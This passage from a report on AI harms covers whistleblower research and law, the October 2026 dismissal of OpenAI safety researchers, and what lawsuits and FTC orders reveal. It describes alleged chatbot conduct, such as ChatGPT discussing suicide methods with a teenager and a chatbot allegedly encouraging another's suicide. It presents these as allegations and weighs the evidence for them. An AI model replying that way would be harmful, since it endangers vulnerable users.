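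Beri and Baker also looked for what had discouraged these people from speaking out. At least 47% faced negative social consequences, at least 43% feared retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on a report, but all of them spoke out anyway. The sample leaves out people who had the same fears and stayed silent, and people whose reports achieved nothing. Beri and Baker name this as a main limitation. They gathered some information about silent colleagues but found it too sparse to publish.

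This selection can distort the retaliation figure. Suppose 100 employees report a problem to their managers, who punish 20 of them. Ten of the punished employees, with little left to lose, go to the press, and so do five of the other 80. Ten of the 15 public whistleblowers, or 67%, have then suffered retaliation, although the rate among everyone who reported was 20%. The figure could also be too low if punishment frightens most people out of going public. The sample is also small, so even for the lists that Beri and Baker sampled from, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 81%.

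Only 13% of the 30 sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker attribute partly to their own reliance on famous cases, because a named person makes a better story. By contrast, 16 of the 22 AI cases that the support organization AIWI has published rest on anonymous sources. Most reports to regulators never become public. Beri and Baker note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and paid awards to 47 people.

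### Pressures inside AI companies

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign broad confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that the terms would have indefinitely barred former employees from criticizing OpenAI, even using public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the terms.

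These agreements make former employees' silence before May 2024 hard to interpret. Someone who never criticized the company may have had no complaint, or may have signed one of the agreements. Bullock and Arnold add that OpenAI's promise didn't change the law that had allowed it to propose such terms, so another developer could try something similar. A court might refuse to enforce the terms, but the threat of a lawsuit can still keep people quiet.

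Dismissals also send a warning to other employees, and outsiders often cannot tell whether they are retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. The timing alone is weak evidence of retaliation, because raising objections is a large part of a safety executive's job and almost any dismissal of one will come soon after an objection.

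#### The October 2026 dispute

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had taken part in OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluator whose staff had joined the outside inquiry.

The three fired employees each gave a different account of why they lost their jobs. As Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak was told in a meeting, with nothing in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's e-mail. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it.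 Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

In a joint letter on October 8, they denied any misconduct in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking concerns to the news site The Information about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access, and wrote that colleagues had become afraid to speak.

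OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face attack.

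*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes reports from later that month that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, another of the outside investigators. Disappearing messages are a normal privacy precaution, but they destroy the record that could show whether anyone shared secrets. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by November 13 what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them.

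Those answers would help, but outsiders would also need to know how OpenAI treats other employees who break the same rules. Its explanation is more credible if it has fired salespeople for similar lapses, while the researchers' account is more credible if it has usually only warned them. The researchers' former colleagues can become more careful without knowing which account is right, because they have seen three people who worked on safety lose their jobs after a dispute over information.

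### How much silence can show

A calculation with invented numbers shows how to weigh silence against testimony. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company is concealing a serious harm. If it is, there is a 30% chance that an insider will say so publicly. If it isn't, there is still a 5% chance that someone will make the accusation because of a misunderstanding or a grudge.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such companies, 200 are concealing a harm, and insiders at 60 of those accuse their company of it. Insiders at 40 of the other 800 make the same accusation. Of the 100 accused companies, 60 are concealing a harm, so an accusation raises the chance of concealment from 20% to 60%. The other 900 companies have no accuser, but 140 of them are concealing a harm, so silence lowers the chance only to about 16%.

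In general, if c is the initial chance of concealment, s the chance that someone speaks when there is concealment, and a the chance that someone speaks when there isn't, then

chance of concealment after testimony = cs / (cs + (1 − c)a)

chance of concealment after silence = c(1 − s) / (c(1 − s) + (1 − c)(1 − a))

The table changes s and a while keeping c at 20%.

| Situation | Speaks if harm is concealed (s) | Speaks if it isn't (a) | Chance of concealment after testimony | Chance after silence |
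|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 30% | 5% | 60% | 16% |
| Retaliation deters everyone equally | 6% | 1% | 60% | 19% |
| Retaliation deters only people with real evidence | 6% | 5% | 23% | 20% |
| Protection encourages mostly well-founded reports | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |
| Protection also encourages many baseless reports | 80% | 40% | 33% | 8% |

When retaliation makes everyone five times less likely to speak, testimony becomes much rarer but stays just as convincing. Silence barely changes the estimate of harm, so a company that punishes critics can't reasonably cite a lack of criticism as evidence that its product is safe.

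The third row is worse for outsiders. People with real evidence are often current employees, who could lose their salaries and shares, while a former employee with a grudge may have nothing left to lose. If retaliation silences only the first group, outsiders learn little more from an accusation than from silence. Good protection against retaliation, by contrast, makes silence reassuring, because people who knew of a serious harm would probably have reported it.

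The number of people who would know also matters. If ten insiders each decide independently whether to speak, with the probabilities in the first row, silence from all ten lowers the chance of concealment to about 1%. With the probabilities in the second row, the chance falls only to 13%. But colleagues don't decide independently, since they sign the same contracts and see the same people lose their jobs. If the same fear keeps all ten quiet, their silence is hardly better evidence than one person's.

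### What the law protects as of December 2026

California's law matters most to American AI workers because so many of them work there. An older statute, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the employer is breaking a law and reports it, even if the employee turns out to be wrong. The protection covers reports to the government, to law enforcement, or to someone inside the company with authority over the matter.

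SB 53, the frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, added protection for employees who report some dangers even when no law has been broken. The text published by FindLaw bars frontier developers from punishing "covered" employees, or silencing them by contract, for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees may also report violations of SB 53's transparency rules. Reports can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate.

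SB 53 covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organization LawAI, finds this category unclear, since it could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team. Neither California law covers contractors, although a court might treat some long-term, full-time contractors as employees. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill. The hundreds of contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies would therefore probably have no protection under either law, even though they read real users' prompts.

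SB 53 also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give anyone who reports a danger monthly updates, and must share the reports and its responses with its directors and officers every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. These records could give a regulator a much better idea of staff concerns than a count of public whistleblowers. According to LawAI, an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs "reasonable cause", a higher standard, to be protected from retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel correctly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under this section of the law if the company then fired them.

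In court, the rules favor the employee. An employee must show that a protected report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can block the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. Damages from an employee's own lawsuit are a more serious threat.

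None of this protects someone who talks to an outside evaluator or a journalist. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety groups, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He reserved judgment on whether OpenAI was right to fire the three researchers. If they also reported a danger to a manager, they might have a claim based on that report, but they would have to show that it contributed to their dismissal.

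#### Europe

European law covers more people. The AI Act applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to violations of the Act, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*. The directive protects contractors and suppliers as well as employees, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site on the Act.

The AI Office opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page invites reports from anyone professionally connected to a company that the office supervises. They can write in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office confirms receipt within seven working days, decides within 14 whether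 it can handle the case, and reports on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

For about the first eight months, people who used the channel could rely on confidentiality but had no automatic protection from retaliation under the directive. That protection began on August 2, 2026. It applies to people whose contracts fall under EU law, as AIWI points out in its guide to the channel. An engineer in San Francisco can report a model sold in Europe to the AI Office, but would probably have to rely on American law for protection if the company found out.

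Workers' protection within the EU may also depend on where they live. By April 2026 all 27 member states had passed laws to implement the directive, but Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) rates none of them as fully compliant.

#### The federal bill

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Most federal protections for their workers cover only particular industries or kinds of wrongdoing. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. As of early December, the protections have not become law.

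The bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one has broken the law. It would also protect reports about security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a model. Companies could not use contracts to take these rights away, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could not stop a former employee from warning the government. Sayidali and colleagues note that the version in the defense bill covers contractors, and that courts applying the same standard under the law for federal employees have not required a catastrophe.

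| Protection | Who is covered | What they may report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees | Suspected violations of law | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors and suppliers, among others | Violations of the AI Act | Applies to the Act since August 2026 |
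| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI workers, including contractors in the defense-bill version | Substantial and specific dangers, security weaknesses and violations of law | Not passed |

### Harms that break no law

Most whistleblower laws are written for employees who have seen something illegal. This works well for fraud, where the law has long been settled, but poorly for new technology. Bullock and Arnold compare AI with Napster, the file-sharing service founded in 1999. At first it was unclear whether Napster was legal, and courts were still settling the status of similar services in 2005. An employee who waited to be sure an AI product was illegal could wait just as long while the product kept harming people.

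An employee might find that a chatbot has described suicide methods to dozens of teenagers, several of whom later died. SB 53's protection for catastrophic risks almost certainly wouldn't apply, because the law requires a single large incident and these deaths were separate. Section 1102.5 would protect the employee only if they could reasonably believe that the company had broken a law, for example by deceiving consumers about the product's safety. The employee may need a lawyer to work out whether they are protected, and if they aren't sure, they have a good reason to say nothing.

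Employees in New York are better protected. LawAI says the state's general whistleblower law covers contractors and protects reports of serious danger to even one person. The federal bill would probably help too, since a chatbot that keeps giving suicide methods to suicidal teenagers is a specific danger to public health. Bullock and Arnold doubt the bill would cover highly speculative fears about future systems, which many AI insiders most want to warn about.

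Employees can safely report more when the law requires companies to disclose more. If a death counts as a serious incident under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and the company fails to report it, the company has broken the Act, and an employee who tells the AI Office is reporting a violation. Similarly, SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false claims about catastrophic risks, so an employee who tells the attorney general that a published safety claim is false is protected even if the underlying danger is legal.

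### The case for limits on disclosure

Few people would want every employee of an AI company to be free to publish whatever they find. An employee who leaks a thousand conversations to prove that a chatbot is dangerous could seriously hurt the users it has already harmed. Even with names removed, a conversation that mentions a school, a job and an illness may identify the user.

Security is another reason, because a leaked description of a company's servers could help someone steal a model. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that some of the information in the investigation of the three researchers concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, OpenAI had a legitimate interest in finding out where the information went, whatever its motives for the dismissals. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) mentions a separate case in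 which authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, but AI companies do have to worry about spying by their own staff.

Bullock and Arnold make a similar argument about trade secrets. If the law protected disclosures to anyone, a disgruntled employee could give valuable designs to a competitor and call it whistleblowing. They approve of the federal bill's solution, which protects reports to government officials and inside the company but not reports to the press or watchdog groups. Limiting who receives a report also reduces the damage from a false one, because an official can check it before the public hears the accusation.

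This compromise depends on officials who can act on what they learn. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behavior. An employee might therefore report a lawful danger to the right official and see nothing happen. At least 40% of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act, and an office without the power to act would confirm such doubts.

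The reasons for secrecy are weak for some records, such as the number of suicidal users waiting for a human reviewer or the rule for how a chatbot answers them. Yet California law gives an employee who shares these with a reporter no more protection than one who leaks a folder of users' conversations.

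## Records obtained by courts and official investigators

A court or government agency can order a company to hand over records that an employee could not safely give to a reporter, even where no law requires the company to file regular reports. These records are often the best evidence of what a company knew. However, most of them become public during a dispute, when it is easy to confuse allegations, exhibits and findings. An allegation is a claim by one side, for example in the complaint that opens a lawsuit. An exhibit is evidence that one side gives the court, such as an e-mail or a chat log. A finding is a conclusion that a judge or jury reaches after weighing the evidence.

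### Who can demand records

American law offers four main routes.

| Route | Who can start it | What they must show | How long it takes | Who sees the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Either side in a lawsuit | A valid legal claim, then that the records are relevant and worth the burden | Often years | The other side; the public only if someone files them in court unsealed |
| Subpoena to an outsider | Either side in a lawsuit | That the outsider's records are relevant | Weeks, or months if contested | As with discovery |
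| Civil investigative demand | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or, in many states, the attorney general | Reason to think the recipient has information about a possible violation | Weeks, or months if contested | The agency, usually in confidence unless it sues |
| Section 6(b) order | The FTC's commissioners, by vote | No suspected violation | 45 days on paper for the 2025 chatbot orders | The agency; the public usually gets a summary |

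A bereaved family suing an AI company would use discovery to seek its records. The company usually responds to the complaint by asking the judge to dismiss it. The judge assumes the family's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim, so a refusal to dismiss is not a finding that the company did anything wrong.

If the case continues, each side can use discovery to demand documents and question witnesses under oath. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), discovery in product-liability cases can cover design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments, and a company may have to go through it even if it later wins. Confidential communications with lawyers are exempt, so an incident review directed by the company's lawyers may never be disclosed. The company can also demand records from the family, such as the user's medical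 history and messages to friends.

Obtaining records through courts and official investigations is slow. The federal litigation over social media and young people began in 2022. *Case Management Order No. 10*, from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, shows that the judge was still setting pretrial dates around the start of 2024. Some of the most revealing internal records became public in November 2025, and the first trial of the states' claims against Meta in that court began in August 2026.

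### The FTC's orders to chatbot companies

The FTC can use orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act to demand information from companies without a lawsuit. In September 2025, its commissioners voted 3–0 to send these orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, the FTC announced. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had pushed for the study partly because of reports that employees might have warned their companies about the risks to young users, according to her statement. The study could check those reports.

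The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) requires companies to provide much of the information that outsiders lack. They must report how many people in each age group used their companion products, and for how long, in each month since January 2022. They must also supply statistics on sexually themed replies to minors, describe how they monitor harm after release, and explain why they rejected any safety measure they considered. A company official must swear to the answers.

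The order covers only information that a company has or controls. A company that has never searched its logs for suicidal users doesn't have to start, but it must say which questions it can't fully answer, and why. The FTC should therefore learn which companies have measured a harm and which haven't. In Dye's model of disclosure, companies can hide bad results because outsiders don't know which companies have measured.

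The FTC will report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymized form, so a parent might read that some chatbots often give minors sexual replies but not learn which ones.

DLA Piper (2025) explains that a company can ask the FTC to limit or cancel an order, and that the FTC can go to court if a company doesn't comply. The agency doesn't use the answers for law enforcement, although they can influence later cases, and it usually publishes a staff report. The FTC's cover letter invited the companies to discuss timing, so the 45-day deadline was negotiable. Lennett's *FTC Opens Inquiry into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* notes that the FTC gave no date for finishing the study. As of early December 2026, almost 15 months later, the agency does not appear to have published any findings.

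The FTC has since opened a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over potential AI risks, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026).

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone and sued OpenAI that August. The conversations were the most important exhibit, and his parents had them before discovery began.

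An FTC commissioner quoted in The Washington Times (2025) said that in those conversations ChatGPT told Adam he didn't "owe anyone" his survival and gave him advice about a method. According to his parents' complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. The parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI's design choices led to his death.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, it said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had thought about suicide for years before using it, and that he had broken the company's terms of use. OpenAI also said the complaint quoted the conversations selectively, and it gave the court fuller transcripts under seal.

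Both counts can be correct, because a reply that recommends a crisis line may also mention suicide. Neither is a good measure of how dangerous the conversations were. A single reply that helped with a method could matter more than a hundred referrals, so a jury would need to read the messages in order. Even with the full log, a jury couldn't tell what Adam would have done without ChatGPT. Discovery could show whether OpenAI's systems flagged the conversations, whether anyone saw the warnings, and what the company's tests had found before it released the model.

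A jury is unlikely to hear the Raine case soon. In February 2026, a judge grouped 12 California lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge could take over, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports. The group includes Raine and a suit by Allan Brooks, whose conversations Adler analyzed. In August, almost a year after the Raines sued, the trial judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

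### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's case against the maker of Character.AI got further but ended without a trial. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024, and she sued that October, alleging that a chatbot had pushed him to kill himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

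Garcia agreed in January 2026 to settle with Character.AI, its two founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). The court documents did not disclose the terms (Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026)).

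No jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death, whether the company should have foreseen the danger, or whether Google shared the responsibility. No appeals court reviewed the ruling on speech, so judges in other cases are free to disagree with it. The settlement may have been the best outcome for the families, who avoided a painful trial and the risk of losing, but it left the central claims as allegations.

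### Twenty million conversations

Courts can compel far larger samples than one teenager's chats. The New York Times and other news organizations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They asked for conversations that would show what ChatGPT does with their articles, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations.

OpenAI objected that this would invade its users' privacy. According to its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), the news organizations conceded that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the infringement claims, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. OpenAI proposed to search for conversations involving the plaintiffs and hand over only those, but Wang refused, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

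Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that, in Wang's view, conversations without the plaintiffs' content could still bear on OpenAI's defense of fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a license. Wang also considered users sufficiently protected because the sample was a small part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order would restrict how the parties could use the material.

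District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. In March, Wang told OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs that predated its filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). None of these orders decided whether OpenAI had infringed copyright.

OpenAI's objection has some merit. The users whose conversations it must hand over are not parties to the case, and a chat can identify its author even without a name. But OpenAI's alternative was to hand over only the matches, which could show that ChatGPT reproduced articles but not in what share of conversations it did so.

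A sample this large could also answer the report's question about suicidal users. Suppose the 20 million conversations were a random sample and one in 2,000 showed signs of suicidal planning. Researchers would then have 10,000 relevant conversations. If 900 of them contained a bad reply, the rate would be 9%, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. Mistakes in judging the replies would probably affect the estimate more than chance would. But the news organizations obtained the logs for a copyright case, and the protective order prevents them from simply passing the logs to suicide researchers. Without names, researchers couldn't match the conversations to death records either.

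### What Meta's compelled records add to leaks

Haugen chose which of Meta's files to copy, but lawyers in the social media litigation could ask for all of the company's research on a subject. Their brief for several school districts quoted some of what they received. Meta opposed unsealing its internal documents, according to *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, 2025), but parts of the record became public in November 2025.

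In 2020, Meta ran a study called Project Mercury with the survey firm Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to internal documents described in The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). This is better evidence of cause than the teenagers' answers on the slides Haugen leaked, but it is still limited. The participants knew they had quit, and people who expect to feel better often report that they do. The study also covered only a week without Facebook, so it can't show how years of using Instagram affect a 13-year-old.

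The study's results are evidence from Meta's own files, but the claim that Meta buried them is an allegation. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. The dates of its internal messages could help settle the dispute, since criticism of the method would be more convincing if staff had made it before they saw the results.

Compelled records are easier to authenticate than leaks. Meta's lawyers produced the documents under a legal duty, so the company can dispute what they mean but can hardly call them forgeries.

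Lawyers can also question the people who worked with the documents. Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, testified that an account could commit 16 violations for prostitution and sexual solicitation before a 17th led to suspension. According to KOAA's *Unsealed court docs allege Meta knew for years about harms*, Jayakumar called this a "very, very high strike threshold" by any measure in the industry. A witness under oath can explain how Instagram applied the rule, which a leaked table might not show, and Meta's lawyers can ask when it applied and whether there were exceptions. A court could still reject Jayakumar's testimony, and the comparison with the industry is a judgment that could be checked against other companies' records.

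A court may not reach a finding even after years of discovery. In the states' case against Meta, the judge declined in 2026 to decide whether particular statements had been deceptive, because neither side had identified them. The judge ordered the states to do so before trial (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *In re*, 2026). The judge also found that there was still a factual dispute over whether a federal children's privacy law applied to Meta.

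In March 2026, verdicts in state courts in New Mexico and California held prominent social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). These verdicts carry much more weight than anything in the school districts' brief because the companies could answer the evidence at trial. They determine liability in those cases, but not what share of young users suffered harm.

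### Which cases reach court

A lawsuit requires someone to notice an injury, connect it to a product and find a lawyer. American injury lawyers commonly work for about a third of what they win. If a case against an AI company costs a law firm $2 million and has a one in four chance of success, the firm can expect to break even only if a win would bring at least $24 million. A case over the death of a child whose phone holds a complete chat log might bring that much. The woman in Porto survived and may have deleted her conversations, so a lawyer would have little reason to take her case. The number of lawsuits is therefore a poor guide to how common a harm is.

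Lawsuits can also come in batches for reasons unrelated to new harm. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight shared lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages. Eight complaints that repeat the same allegation are not eight independent confirmations of it. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that specializes in such cases, announced three more suits against OpenAI that week. If a group like this hires more lawyers, the number of cases can rise even if chatbots become safer.

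In a lawsuit, each side picks exhibits that help it win. The school districts had no reason to quote a reassuring Meta study, and Meta has no reason to volunteer an embarrassing one in its own briefs. A trial corrects some of this, because each side can show the jury what the other left out. One side's brief, read alone, is selective much like a leak, although its documents are easier to authenticate.

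A settlement can stop that correction early. Meta's trial against the states was due to last through October 2026, but Meta settled less than ten days after it began, so the jury never ruled on the evidence. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). The amount doesn't establish guilt, because a company that expected to win might still pay $17 billion to avoid a one in ten chance of losing $170 billion. The deal also includes stronger child-safety measures, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). It may therefore do more for children than a verdict would have.

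### Keeping records sealed

Most of what companies hand over in discovery stays private. A protective order typically lets the parties use confidential records only in the lawsuit, and often requires them to return or destroy the records when the case ends. The public is most likely to see a document when one side files it with the court, because anyone who wants to keep it secret must then usually persuade the judge to seal it.

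In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In lawsuits over the shooting, survivors and the provincial government accuse OpenAI of negligence. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the court to seal the killer's ChatGPT conversations. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that they had not shown compelling reasons that outweighed the public's interest in access, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

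OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law and the continuing police investigation as reasons for secrecy. Corley noted that the police had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic messages, but failed to show that it covers ChatGPT. Whether the act covers ChatGPT could matter in other cases, because courts have held that it stops e-mail providers from giving users' messages to private litigants without consent.

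Corley allowed narrow redactions, including for advice on making weapons and explosives, but refused to remove potentially sexual material. She reasoned that a central issue was how ChatGPT replied to a user who had said she was a minor with mental health problems. She wrote only that ChatGPT had "allegedly" responded to requests for violent sexual fantasies. The ruling concerns public access to the conversations and does not decide whether OpenAI was negligent. Corley ordered the release of the remaining conversations on December 8.
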